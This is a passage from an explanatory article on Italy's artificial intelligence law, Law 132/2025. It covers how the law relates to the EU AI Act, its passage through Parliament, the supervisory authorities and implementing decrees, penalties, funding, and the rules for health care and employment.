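# Italy's Artificial Intelligence Law (Law 132/2025)

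## How the law was made and how EU law limits it

Law 132 of 23 September 2025 is Italy's framework law on artificial intelligence, in force since 10 October 2025. Its 28 articles set out general principles, name the authorities that supervise AI, and lay down rules for health care, work, the professions, public offices and the courts. They also amend copyright and criminal law and authorise the government to write further rules by decree. The law omits much of what a reader might expect because the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, already governs which AI systems companies may sell and use anywhere in the EU. An Italian statute may neither copy nor contradict that Act, and Parliament spent much of the bill's passage cutting the text to fit those limits.

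### The AI Act and the room it leaves

The AI Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring and the exploitation of people made vulnerable by age or disability. Makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help judges research facts and law, must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight before the systems can go on sale. Transparency rules apply to chatbots and image generators, so that people can tell when they are dealing with a machine or looking at its output. The Act imposes no duties on most other systems, such as spam filters. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models that can perform many tasks and that other products build on.

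As an EU regulation, the AI Act binds companies and authorities in Italy directly, without an Italian act. In the *Variola* judgment of 1973, the EU Court of Justice held that a state therefore may not reproduce a regulation in national law and so disguise the rule's EU origin. Burelli (2026) recalls in *Principi e finalità della legge italiana*, a commentary on Article 1 of Law 132/2025, that Italy had lost a case on much the same point earlier in 1973. This matters in practice because people can invoke a right that comes from EU law against a conflicting Italian statute, but will not think to do so if they believe the statute created the right.

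States must still appoint their supervisory authorities and set penalties within the AI Act's limits. Commentators disagree on whether states may also regulate how people use AI in a hospital or a courtroom. Burelli (2025), in *Ancora sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"*, argues that because the AI Act applies across all sectors, a national restriction on a use it leaves free conflicts with it. An article in Il Sole 24 Ore disagrees, arguing that the Act regulates access to the market and could never have answered every legal question AI raises. Baldini (2025) takes a middle position, describing the rules on use as "selective harmonisation" that leaves states some autonomy. Parts of the AI Act support that description. Article 2(11), for example, lets states protect workers more generously than the Act does.

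The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 but applies in stages. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and the rules on general-purpose models, national authorities and penalties mostly followed on 2 August 2025. Most of the remainder was originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, and the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment and justice, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The EU legislature adopted the amending act on 8 July 2026. *Regolamento (UE) 2026/1744* (Parlamento europeo e Consiglio, 2026) attributes the change to late technical standards and late national supervisory arrangements. Under its preamble, national authorities should also avoid overlaps and divergent readings when they supervise national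 laws. Law 132 came into force well before the high-risk rules it is supposed to accompany.

### From cabinet to final vote

The Italian cabinet approved the bill on 23 April 2024, four weeks before the EU's member states gave final approval to the AI Act. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni and Justice Minister Carlo Nordio presented it to the Senate on 20 May as bill S.1146, which had 26 articles.

The bill left much of the lawmaking to the government through delegations. Under Article 76 of the Italian Constitution, Parliament may delegate its legislative power to the government only for a defined subject, for a limited time, and with principles and criteria that the government must follow. The government then drafts a legislative decree, normally consults the parliamentary committees, and adopts a text with the same force as a statute. The Constitutional Court can strike down a decree that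 exceeds its delegation. The Court is stricter about criminal law, where Parliament must itself set the type of penalty and its maximum, as the Senate's justice committee warned in March 2025. The bill gave the government twelve months. The Senate's committee on EU policies asked for three, so that Italian rules would be ready by August 2025, but Parliament kept the longer term, and the government used it for two decrees in September and October 2026.

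The Senate passed an amended bill on 20 March 2025. The amendments removed an article on labelling AI-generated content, gave the government power to legislate on the data and algorithms used to train AI, and required AI systems for public use to run on servers in Italy. The Chamber of Deputies removed the server requirement three months later. *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Senato della Repubblica, 2025), the parallel-text print numbered 1146-B, shows that the Chamber also added a clause protecting democratic debate from unlawful interference, tied the rule on children to data protection law, and dropped a requirement that ethics committees approve certain health research.

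The Chamber passed the bill on 25 June 2025 by 136 votes to 94, with 5 abstentions. The Democratic Party, the largest opposition party, voted against it, and the full title of its briefing, Deputati PD's *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), lists money, protection for workers and security for sensitive data as missing from the bill. The Senate accepted the Chamber's text on 17 September 2025 by 77 votes to 55, with 2 abstentions.

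### What the Commission objected to

The Senate made most of its changes to the bill in response to a letter from the European Commission. Under the TRIS procedure, a member state must notify the Commission of draft technical rules and wait at least three months before adopting them. If the Commission sees a conflict with EU law, it sends a "detailed opinion". Italy notified the bill on 2 August 2024, according to Agrati's *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche* (2025). The Commission replied in early November, warning that it might open infringement proceedings if Italy ignored its remarks.

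Only two provisions, a preference for Italian data centres in public purchasing and the labelling article, formally counted as technical rules. The Commission's opinion also covered the bill's definitions and included a reminder about the independence of the supervisory authorities, according to the Senate EU policies committee's ten-point summary, printed in Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). A week before listing those points, the committee had found no incompatibility with EU law. Burelli, who worked from a record of the Chamber, wrongly concluded that the Commission had left the definitions alone because only the two provisions counted as technical rules.

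| Subject | First draft, 2024 | Commission's objection | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation to EU law, Art. 1(2) | Read the law in line with "European Union law" | Name the AI Act | Read and apply the law in line with the AI Act |
| Definitions, Art. 2 | Own definitions of AI system and AI model | The model definition differs; refer to the AI Act without copying it | Cross-references to the AI Act; own definition of "data" stays |
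| Public purchasing, Art. 5 | Buyers are to prefer suppliers that keep "critical" data in Italy | Clarify "critical" and confine it to national security | Buyers may prefer suppliers that keep "strategic" data in Italy |
| Patients, Art. 7(3) | Right to know of AI use, its benefits and its decision logic | Confine the duty to the fact of use | Right to know of AI use |
| Professions, now Art. 13 | AI "permitted" only for support tasks | Lift limits on systems that are not high-risk | AI "aimed at" support tasks only |
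| Courts, now Art. 15 | AI only for office organisation and legal research | Align with the AI Act's exemption for systems that do not sway decisions | Judges keep every decision on law, facts and evidence |
| Labelling, former Art. 23 | Visible "IA" mark or audio notice; duties for video platforms | Overlaps with Article 50 of the AI Act, and the mark goes beyond it | Deleted |

The changes resolve the objections to different degrees. Deleting the labelling article fully resolved the objection to it. In the provision on the professions, only a participle changed. The law still includes a preference for Italian data centres, though it is now optional, and Agrati considers this preference hard to reconcile with free movement within the EU.

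Burelli reads Article 1(2), the instruction to respect the AI Act, as a moving reference, so when the EU amends the Act or the Court of Justice interprets it, the meaning of the Italian law changes too. On that reading, the 2026 amendments to the Act took effect in the Italian law without any action by Parliament. She also sets out two objections to the clause. It is superfluous because the AI Act already prevails over Italian statutes, and it might suggest that the Act applies in Italy because Parliament wished it to.

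For "AI models", Article 2 uses the AI Act's definition of general-purpose models, the only kind of model that the AI Act defines. A small model that a hospital trains to spot one type of tumour is therefore not an "AI model" under the Italian law, though a product built on it may well be an "AI system". The law has its own definition of "data" as any digital representation of acts, facts or information, which matches the wording in the EU's Data Governance Act of 2022. Burelli (2026), in *Le definizioni nella legge italiana*, objects more strongly to this definition, calling it new, autonomous and out of line with the specialised terms in the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's general data protection regulation. Since the definition already existed in EU law, it is not new. The fault, if there is one, is that the Italian text borrows it without acknowledging the source, which is closer to the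 *Variola* problem.

The law's broadest answer to the Commission is Article 3(5), which the Senate committees inserted. Under this clause, the law creates no new duties beyond those in the AI Act "for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models". The clause answers the charge of gold-plating, the practice of adding national duties to EU ones, but it does not by itself make the law compatible with EU law. If another article does impose a new duty, a court has to decide which of the two provisions prevails.

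### Principles without new duties

The rest of Article 3 lists principles. Research, development and use of AI must respect constitutional rights, EU law and the values of transparency, proportionality, security, data protection, accuracy, non-discrimination, equality of the sexes and sustainability. Developers must use data and processes that are correct, reliable and appropriate to the sector. People must keep their autonomy and their power to decide, and must be able to oversee AI and intervene. AI must not damage democratic life. Cybersecurity is required throughout a system's life, and people with disabilities are guaranteed full access.

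It is unclear which systems the list of principles covers. The Senate added "general-purpose" to the first three paragraphs in a position where, in Italian, it can qualify "models" alone or both "systems and models". If it qualifies both, the principles would not cover a single-purpose system such as a credit-scoring tool. Article 3(5) separates the two nouns clearly, so the drafters knew how to do it. A court would probably reject the narrow reading because it would defeat the purpose of the article.

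The law's principles add no duties, but Burelli thinks they still matter. She treats the aims in Article 1 as a general clause that guides the interpretation of everything after it, including the government's decrees. She worries that by restating EU principles in Italian words, the law allows national interpretation that an EU regulation is meant to prevent. Agrati is more dismissive, arguing that the text largely repeats the AI Act and lacks the technical and operational content of an implementing measure. She expects officials to turn first to the Italian rule, because it is closer to hand, and to leave any conflict to years of litigation. The Italian parliament's briefing for a December 2025 meeting in Brussels, which Burelli quotes, presents the law's limited content as intentional: the law defines principles, allocates powers and delegates, and does not add layers of compliance.

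These positions are fairly compatible. A principle can help a judge choose between two readings of a rule, and it can help a citizen challenge a public office's decision. But it is a poor basis for fining a company, because Article 3(5) gives the company an immediate defence. The disability guarantee shows how little a principle can require. When asked what the guarantee would cost, the government told the Senate's budget committee that accessible design requires attention during development but no extra effort, and therefore no extra money.

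Article 6 excludes national security and defence from the law. The exclusion covers the intelligence services, the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) when it protects national security, the armed forces, and the police when they act for national security against certain serious offences. The Senate added the police to this list. These bodies must still respect constitutional rights and the clause on democratic life, and the quality requirements for data and development still apply to the systems they build. Regulations under the 2007 law on the intelligence services and the 2021 decree on ACN set out the details. The AI Act has its own exemption for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and Italy cannot widen it. A police system that is also used for ordinary investigations therefore falls under the AI Act, regardless of Article 6.

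### A thirteen-year-old opens a chatbot account

Article 4(4) is the hardest provision to reconcile with the law's no-new-obligations clause. It requires the consent of whoever holds parental responsibility for children under 14 to access AI technologies and for the processing of personal data that follows (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025).

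Under Article 4, a 13-year-old needs the consent of a parent or guardian to open a chatbot account. The article does not prescribe how the company should check the child's age or confirm that the consenting adult is really the child's parent. If the company asks only for a date of birth, the child can avoid the consent requirement by entering an earlier year. The nearest standard is in Article 8 of the GDPR, which requires "reasonable efforts" to verify parental consent in light of the available technology.

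Article 4 also sets no penalty for a breach, whether for the parent, the child or the company. The company can, however, be fined under the GDPR, by up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaching the rule on children's consent, and up to twice that if it had no valid legal basis for using the data. The Garante, the data protection authority, had already acted on such grounds before Law 132 existed. In 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because ChatGPT had no age check, and the service was unavailable in Italy for about a month.

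Italy had already chosen 14 as the age of digital consent in its privacy code in 2018. The GDPR sets that age at 16 but lets states lower it to 13. The consent rule is narrower than Article 4(4). It applies only when an online service is offered directly to a child and the company relies on consent as its legal ground for processing data, so it may not cover a chatbot that works without an account and stores nothing. Article 4(4) requires a parent's consent for a child under 14 to access AI at all. Read literally, it covers search engines with AI summaries, translation apps and the opponents in video games.

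The AI Act contains no parental consent rule, so Article 4(4) would go beyond it if companies must now keep out children whose parents have not agreed. One way to reconcile Article 4(4) with Article 3(5) is to treat Article 4(4) as a rule about children's legal capacity and limit Article 3(5) to technical and commercial duties of the kind the AI Act imposes. Another is to give Article 3(5) priority, so that Article 4(4) merely repeats existing data protection law. The Chamber's amendment, which added the words on data processing and a reference to the GDPR and the privacy code, supports the second reading. The first fits the wording better, since "access" would otherwise add nothing. The Commission's ten points did not address Article 4(4).

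Companies based in Ireland, including the European arms of several large AI providers, can also rely on the Court of Justice's 2023 *Google Ireland* judgment, which held that a member state may not impose general and abstract duties on online services established in another member state. That principle does not cover data protection, so the requirement of consent to data processing is safe from this argument, but the separate requirement of consent to access is much more open to challenge.

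From the age of 14, children no longer need a parent's consent to access AI systems. They can also consent to the processing of their own data, provided the company explains it in terms that are easy to find and understand. Paid subscriptions are different because full capacity to enter contracts still begins at 18. The Senate's justice committee had asked for clearer and stricter conditions that would vary with the child's maturity and the system's risk class, but the law kept the single age threshold.

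### The first national AI law in the EU?

The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* (2025) describes Italy as the first member state with a "dedicated and comprehensive national framework" for AI. The claim is right about the law's breadth, but Italy's was not the first national statute on AI. Denmark passed an act in May 2025 that named its AI Act authorities and gave them powers, and it took effect on 2 August 2025, before the Italian Senate's final vote. The Danish act is an implementing measure and does not cover hospitals, workplaces or criminal law.

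The government also justified the law by its breadth. In its technical analysis, it maintained that the bill did not overlap with the AI Act but accompanied it "in the spaces proper to domestic law". In its impact assessment, it presented Italian competitiveness as a strategic aim. The parliamentary briefing of December 2025 went further and described the law as anticipating, in some fields, choices that Europe would make only later.

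Agrati points out that the government introduced its bill before the AI Act was finished, and she warns that national rules adopted so early may be "already old" once the Commission issues its own implementing measures. Burelli thought the bill's purpose was mainly, if not exclusively, political, and found the parts she examined superfluous even after correction. Her assessment, from February 2025, fits the definitions and general principles better than the other provisions. The under-14 rule, for example, has no counterpart in the AI Act, so it does more than repeat EU law, but this also leaves it open to challenge.

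## Who supervises AI in Italy, and with what money

Article 20 of Law 132 gives two existing government agencies the job of enforcing the AI Act in Italy. The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) is the notifying authority, which assesses, appoints and monitors the bodies that certify AI systems before they go on sale. The National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) is the market surveillance authority. It inspects systems, penalises breaches and acts as Italy's single contact point for the EU institutions.

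Most enforcement will fall to ACN. The AI Act lets the makers of most listed high-risk systems, including tools for recruitment, credit scoring and school admissions, check their own compliance. Outside certifiers are needed mainly for certain biometric systems and for AI inside products that already needed certification, such as lifts. AgID will therefore handle fewer cases than ACN, although Article 20 presents the two agencies as equals. Both must also promote the industry they police, AgID for AI in general and ACN for AI in cybersecurity.

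### Which authority for which system

The Bank of Italy, the markets regulator CONSOB and the insurance supervisor IVASS oversee high-risk AI that financial firms use in providing financial services. The government's explanatory report on draft decree no. 421, printed in Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), assigns creditworthiness systems to the Bank of Italy and insurance systems to IVASS. CONSOB therefore has no category of its own unless the EU adds to its list of high-risk uses.

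Article 20 preserved the Garante's powers under data protection law without adding to them. Decree 179/2026 also made it a market surveillance authority for the systems covered by Article 74(8) of the AI Act. These are high-risk biometric systems, including emotion recognition, only when used for law enforcement, border management, justice or democracy, and other high-risk systems for policing, migration, courts and elections. Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act* summarises the fields as biometrics, emotion recognition and justice, which makes the role sound broader than it is. For example, a shop that uses a camera to read its customers' moods would answer to ACN under the AI Act, and to the Garante only under data protection law.

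AGCOM, the communications authority, keeps its role as Italy's coordinator for the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms.

| AI system | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Recruitment or school admissions tool | ACN |
| Bank's credit-scoring system | Bank of Italy |
| Pricing of life or health insurance | IVASS |
| Face or emotion recognition for police or border guards | Garante |
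| Legal research tool for judges | Garante |
| Safety component in a lift | ACN, jointly with the ministry responsible for the product |
| General-purpose model | The European Commission's AI Office |

The joint arrangement for products comes from draft no. 421. Under the draft, ACN could also call on the ministries' local offices, the customs agency and the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's financial police. If ACN and a ministry disagreed over who had jurisdiction, the industry ministry would convene a technical meeting to settle it.

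A committee in the prime minister's office coordinates the authorities. Its members are the directors general of AgID and ACN and the head of the government's Department for Digital Transformation. Senior representatives of the three financial supervisors attend when a matter concerns them. The Garante and AGCOM have no seat under Article 20. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Hi-tech rules* reports that balancing the different administrative bodies was difficult throughout the drafting of the decrees.

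### How the government used its delegations

Article 20 named the authorities but left most of their powers to later decrees. Law 132 contains three delegations allowing the government to issue decrees for this and other purposes, each with a deadline of twelve months from 10 October 2025.

The first, in Article 24(1) and (2), required the government to bring Italian law into line with the AI Act. Its criteria include giving the authorities all the supervisory powers in the Act, setting penalties within the Act's limits, providing for AI training and regulating police use of AI. The second, in Article 24(3) to (5), covers unlawful uses of AI and includes new offences, civil liability and the use of AI in criminal investigations.

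Article 16 contains the third delegation of power to the government, to write comprehensive rules on the data, algorithms and mathematical methods used to train AI. The government was to identify the cases that needed rules, set the rights and duties of whoever uses such material, and provide for damages, injunctions and penalties. Disputes would go to the courts' specialised business sections. Where the AI Act applies, the government's decree could not add obligations.

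The cabinet gave two draft decrees preliminary approval on 10 June 2026. Draft no. 418 dealt with police use and liability, and no. 421 with the authorities, training and work. On 3 July Luca Ciriani, the minister for relations with Parliament, sent no. 421 to the Senate and asked the committees to treat it as urgent. The government was still waiting for opinions from the Garante and the Unified Conference, which represents regions and local authorities. It also lacked opinions from AgID and ACN, the two agencies whose powers the draft defined.

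The Garante gave its opinion eleven days later. In Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), it approved draft no. 421 on four conditions:

- It wanted the power to issue guidelines in its own fields, as the draft allowed the other authorities to do.
- Its penalty proceedings should follow the privacy code, including the code's rule on where the proceeds of fines go.
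- The decree should settle whether the state is directly responsible when the Garante itself certifies a system, as the AI Act requires for some biometric systems used by police and border authorities.
- It should take part in sandbox projects that involve personal data.

The government had to ask for this opinion but did not have to follow it. The cabinet gave final approval on 4 August, after the parliamentary committees and the Unified Conference had also reported. The texts had changed by then (noze, *Italian AI Act decrees*, 2026). Decree 160/2026, dated 9 September, took effect on 30 September (NT+ Diritto, *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale*, 2026). Decree 179/2026 is dated 7 October, three days before the deadline, and took effect on 23 October.

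Draft no. 421 had 51 articles, and the final decree has 54, according to Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale che cosa cambia con le nuove regole targate Ue* (2026). The division of work among the authorities stayed the same, and the articles that set it out kept their draft numbers. In July, a month after the cabinet first approved the draft, the EU postponed the main high-risk duties, and the final penalty rules take account of the new dates. As noze explains, this keeps Italy from penalising conduct that EU law does not yet forbid.

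The delegation in Article 16 appears to have gone unused. Together, the two drafts relied on every criterion in Article 24, but neither cited Article 16. Draft no. 421 protected training data, algorithms and mathematical methods as trade secrets. This provision uses terms from Article 16 but falls well short of comprehensive rules on their use. It also raises a constitutional question, because the AI Act does not ask states to change their trade secrets law, and a delegation to implement the Act is therefore a weaker basis for the provision than Article 16 would have been. If no draft went to Parliament under Article 16, that power lapsed on 10 October 2026, and the government would need a new delegation.

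### From a complaint to a fine

Suppose a retailer uses software from a Milan company to rank job applicants, and in early 2028 a rejected applicant suspects that the software marks down older people. The high-risk duties for recruitment tools apply only from 2 December 2027, so ACN could not fine the Milan company for breaching them before then.

The applicant can complain to ACN. The AI Act allows complaints from anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken its rules, and the complainant need not prove personal loss. Under draft no. 421, ACN could also start a case after a report of a serious incident or on its own initiative. AgID would have no role in this case, because the maker of a recruitment tool certifies its own product.

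ACN then asks the company for its technical documentation. Article 24 of the law required the decree to let the market surveillance authority demand information, inspect remotely or on site without warning, and check how companies test high-risk systems in real conditions. The AI Act also gives it access to the training data. ACN can ask for the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient.

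If ACN finds that the company never examined its data for age bias, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the software within at most 15 working days. If other EU countries are affected, ACN informs the Commission and those countries' authorities. If the company does nothing, it faces a ban on the product in Italy. The Garante may meanwhile open its own case under data protection law, and the draft required the authorities to share information when their work overlaps.

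The fine comes on top of these measures. For most breaches by makers and users of high-risk systems, the AI Act sets a maximum of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the Milan company had a turnover of €200 million, 3 per cent would be €6 million, so the maximum would be €15 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower figure, so with a turnover of €20 million the company would risk at most €600,000. When setting the fine, the authority considers factors such as the gravity of the breach, the number of people affected and the company's cooperation.

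The Act's other maximums are €35 million or 7 per cent for banned practices, and €7.5 million or 1 per cent for giving authorities false or misleading information. When an Italian government brings national law into line with EU law, it can normally set administrative fines of no more than €150,000. Parliament had to lift that limit to allow the Act's larger fines, and did so in Article 24 of the Italian law.

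Sources differ on Italy's maximum fines. In June the Consiglio dei Ministri (2026), Italy's cabinet, announced that the decree would set lower maximums than the EU's, according to each operator's responsibility in the supply chain. Il Sole 24 Ore reported the full European maximum of €35 million or 7 per cent for banned practices. Both can be right if the lower maximums apply only to operators with less responsibility, such as distributors. In that case, the retailer in the example might face a lower maximum than the software company.

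Draft no. 421 also required the authorities to publish their penalty decisions online. They were to remove names where publication would be disproportionate, create a cybersecurity risk or damage a criminal investigation.

Italy's penalty rules took effect almost fifteen months after the EU's deadline of August 2025. A company that used a banned system before they took effect would have a strong argument against a fine, since Italian law bars retroactive administrative penalties.

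### Testing under supervision

A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test an AI system under an authority's supervision before putting it on the market. Under the AI Act, a company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined for breaches of the Act during the test, but it still has to compensate anyone it harms.

Law 132 makes AgID and ACN jointly responsible for Italy's sandbox. They must consult the defence ministry on systems with both civilian and military uses, and the justice ministry on systems for the courts. Draft no. 421 set up a single "Italian experimentation space for AI", run by an operational group with equal numbers from each agency. It allowed universities and research centres to help with technical assessments, and financial technology companies to run the kind of supervised trial already open to them. The draft left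 the services offered and the entry conditions to later decrees by the two agencies.

The Garante objected that the draft's article on the sandbox did not mention it, even though Article 57(10) of the AI Act requires states to involve data protection authorities when a sandbox project processes personal data.

### How independent the agencies are

AgID and ACN are government agencies. The prime minister appoints the head of each and is responsible for national cybersecurity policy. The Garante is more independent of the government, since Parliament elects its members for a single seven-year term.

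The AI Act sets two standards of independence. Article 70 requires every national authority to act independently, impartially and without bias. Article 74(8) is stricter for high-risk systems in policing, border control, justice and elections. For these, a state must choose its data protection authority or another body with equivalent guarantees, including freedom from outside instructions and control over its own staff. In March 2024, a month before the cabinet approved the bill, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, told Parliament and the government that it had the independence and expertise to apply the AI Act. Later that year, the Commission reminded Italy about independence in its opinion on the bill.

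The government kept the two agencies. In June 2026 it said the decrees took account of everything the Commission had raised in their exchanges. Its concession in practice was to give the Garante a new role, which brings Italy into line with Article 74(8) of the AI Act. The legal basis for this role is slightly awkward, because Article 24 of Law 132/2025 provides for giving powers to the authorities in Article 20 within the limits of their designation, and Article 20 mentions the Garante only to leave its powers unchanged. However, the government can point to another criterion in the delegation, which allows any change to existing law needed to comply fully with the AI Act.

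The objection still has force for ACN, whose own position did not change. Ministries also use high-risk AI, for example to decide who receives welfare benefits, and ACN is responsible for supervising those systems. An agency whose head is appointed by the prime minister would therefore have to investigate the prime minister's own administration. The case for ACN is practical, since it already supervises companies and public bodies under EU cybersecurity rules, and using an existing agency avoids the cost of a new one. In its July 2026 opinion on draft no. 421, the Garante did not reopen the question and concentrated on its own powers and funding.

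Other member states have also relied on bodies close to government. Spain created a specialised agency, AESIA, in 2023 and attached it to the digital ministry. Under a draft bill that the Spanish cabinet approved in March 2025, the data protection agency would supervise biometric and border systems, the governing council of the judiciary would supervise systems used in the courts, and the electoral board would supervise those used in elections. In its bill of February 2026, the German government chose the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy, and placed an independent chamber inside it for the most sensitive systems. German data protection authorities had argued that they should supervise those systems. Denmark's 2025 act made the Agency for Digital Government the main authority, alongside the data protection agency and the body that administers the courts.

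Italy's choice of a government agency is therefore fairly ordinary, but unlike these three countries, Italy gave the general role to its cybersecurity agency. Denmark's authorities had working powers more than a year before Italy's.

### One billion euros of permission to invest

The largest sum in Law 132 is in Article 23, which authorises investments of up to one billion euros from the Venture Capital Support Fund, set up under a 2018 law. The figure is a ceiling, and Law 132 adds no money to reach it. CDP Venture Capital, a state-controlled fund manager, makes the investments, either through funds dedicated to the technologies the article covers or alongside its other funds.

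The investments take the form of equity, meaning shares in a company, or quasi-equity, which covers instruments between shares and loans. The state can profit if a company grows and lose its stake if the company fails. The money is for innovative small and medium-sized companies, from their first experiments to expansion, and for companies of any size that might become "national technology champions". All recipients must have a place of business in Italy.

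AI companies share the billion euros with cybersecurity, quantum technology and telecommunications, including 5G. Article 23 reserves no portion for AI, sets no minimum and gives no date by which the fund must invest. It also doesn't require anyone to publish a running total, so the billion-euro figure doesn't show how much Italian AI companies have received.

The investments are supposed to follow the national AI strategy. Under Article 19, the prime minister's office prepares the strategy in agreement with AgID and ACN, and a committee of ministers approves it at least every two years. Parliament receives a monitoring report each year. The government has appointed experts to update the strategy for 2026 to 2028, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Legislative decrees*.

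The only new spending in the law is much smaller. Article 21 gives the foreign ministry €300,000 a year in 2025 and 2026, taken from an existing reserve, for pilot projects that use AI in its services to citizens and businesses. Article 27 forbids every other part of the law from adding to public spending, so public bodies must carry out their new tasks with the staff and money they already have.

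This restriction affects the supervisors most. The AI Act requires states to give their authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources, including staff who understand AI, data protection and fundamental rights. Italy's law gives ACN and AgID new duties but provides no extra funds for them. The Garante described its own funding as insufficient for its many tasks, including the new ones, and called for a full review. Its request about the proceeds of fines also concerns its funding, because the privacy code returns half of them to the Garante for inspections and public information. Fines are a poor substitute for regular funding, because an authority that depends on them for part of its budget has an incentive to impose them.

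The decree's €100 million for teacher training is most likely existing money with a new purpose. Article 24(6) bars the decrees from creating new costs, and a technical report by the Governo italiano (2026) on a 53-article version of the draft found no additional burden on public finances. The cabinet announced the €100 million in June without naming a budget line, and the sum remained in the published decree, as Zazoom's *Il decreto sull’intelligenza artificiale approda in Gazzetta* (2026) reported. Besides AI, the plan is meant to help schools deal with digital addiction and the misuse of social media.

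## Rules for health care, work, public offices and courts

Articles 7 to 15 of Law 132 generally allow AI to assist with decisions, but require that a person make them and that those affected can find out AI was used. The rules for work and the courts each omit one of these requirements. Article 11 requires employers to inform workers about AI use but does not reserve decisions to a human, a requirement added later by Decree 179/2026. Article 15 reserves decisions to judges but does not give the parties to a case a right to know that the court used AI.

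The articles set no penalties of their own, so enforcement depends mostly on older law.

| Field | Who decides | Who is entitled to know | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care, Art. 7 | The doctor | The patient | A claim for damages |
| Work, Art. 11 and Decree 179/2026 | A person, for hiring, sanctions and dismissal | The worker | Fines under a 1997 decree; void sanctions |
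| Professions, Art. 13 | The professional | The client | Discipline by the professional body; a negligence claim |
| Public offices, Art. 14 | The official | The people concerned | Annulment of the decision |
| Courts, Art. 15 | The judge | Nobody specified | An appeal |

### The doctor's decision and the patient's right

Under Article 7, AI may support prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy, for example by reading mammograms, but the decision always rests with "those who practise the medical profession". FNOMCeO, the national federation of doctors' orders, sent the text to its local presidents a day after publication. The subject line of its *Comunicazione n. 92* describes Article 7 with the words "medical act", which suggests that the federation sees the article as protecting work that only doctors may do. Article 7's wording fits less well when other staff decide, such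 as an emergency department nurse who uses AI to rank patients by urgency.

Article 7 gives patients the right to know that a hospital uses AI, but does not specify who must tell them, when, or in what form. The AI Act imposes a similar duty only for the high-risk uses on its own list, such as recruitment. Diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is on that list, so the duty does not apply. Article 7 therefore gives patients a right that the AI Act does not, and a hospital could cite the law's no-new-obligations clause against it. That defence looks weak, since the European Commission asked Italy only to narrow the right, and Italy did so.

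Article 7 sets no fine for a hospital that fails to tell patients it uses AI. A patient who suffers harm can sue, and Italian courts compensate people whose doctors failed to inform them properly before treatment. The patient would normally have to show that the information would have changed her choice, which is hard when the undisclosed fact is that a radiologist used AI software as an aid.

Hospitals must also use reliable AI systems and data, which must be checked and updated periodically, though Article 7 doesn't specify who must do this. The article forbids using AI with discriminatory criteria to select who gets care.

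### Reusing patient records without fresh consent

Article 8 recognises a substantial public interest in research on AI for prevention, diagnosis, treatment, drug development, prostheses and public health, among other purposes. The GDPR generally prohibits the use of health data, but one of its exceptions covers substantial public interests recognised in law. A hospital might therefore be able to use this exception to train its own AI model on old mammograms that it collected to treat patients.

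The recognition extends to public bodies, private non-profit bodies and the research hospitals known as IRCCS. A commercial health company qualifies only in a project that includes one of these organisations, so a drug maker working alone cannot rely on Article 8.

To use the mammograms, the hospital first removes direct identifiers such as names and tax codes. It then informs patients, which it can do with a general notice on its website. It doesn't need new consent, even where the law originally required it. It sends the Garante a description of the project's safeguards, including its security measures and impact assessment, and lists any outside firms that will process the data. It can start after 30 days unless the Garante has blocked the project.

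The GDPR still applies in full to records with the names removed, because a rare disease, a date of birth and a small town may be enough to identify someone. The Garante can inspect, stop or fine the project at any stage. Article 8 also allows the same organisations, after informing patients, to anonymise records or turn them into synthetic data, which are artificial records with similar statistical patterns. AGENAS, the national agency that supports the regional health services, may write guidelines on how to do this.

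The weak point is the check before a project begins. FNOMCeO points out that the Chamber dropped the ethics committees' approval. The Garante is now the only outside body that sees these data uses in advance, and a project can start if it doesn't object within 30 days. With its limited funding, it will have trouble reading every file in that time. Researchers can reasonably reply that asking 40,000 former patients for consent is slow and costly, that some will have died, and that those who answer may differ from those who don't.

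Article 9 required the health minister to issue a further decree setting the simplest procedures that the GDPR permits for research data. The 120-day deadline expired on 7 February 2026, and it is unclear whether the minister has issued the decree. A late decree would still be valid, and Article 8 applies without it.

Article 10 creates a national AI platform, which AGENAS designs, runs and controls. The platform is to offer non-binding suggestions to doctors in daily practice and to other health professionals who take on patients' care, and to help the public use the services of community health centres. Before it can operate, AGENAS must agree with the regions on what the services are. AGENAS must then assess the effect on privacy and specify the data and security measures, after consulting the health ministry, the Garante and ACN. It may collect only the data strictly necessary for those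 services. Like other public bodies, AGENAS must do all this without extra staff or money, according to the text in the Gazzetta Ufficiale.

### What employers owe workers

Article 11 requires AI at work to be safe, reliable and transparent, and to respect workers' dignity and privacy. It also prohibits discrimination, which Italian courts had already ruled against. In December 2020 the Bologna labour court held that Deliveroo's system for ranking riders discriminated because it treated a missed shift the same way whether the rider was ill, on strike or merely absent.

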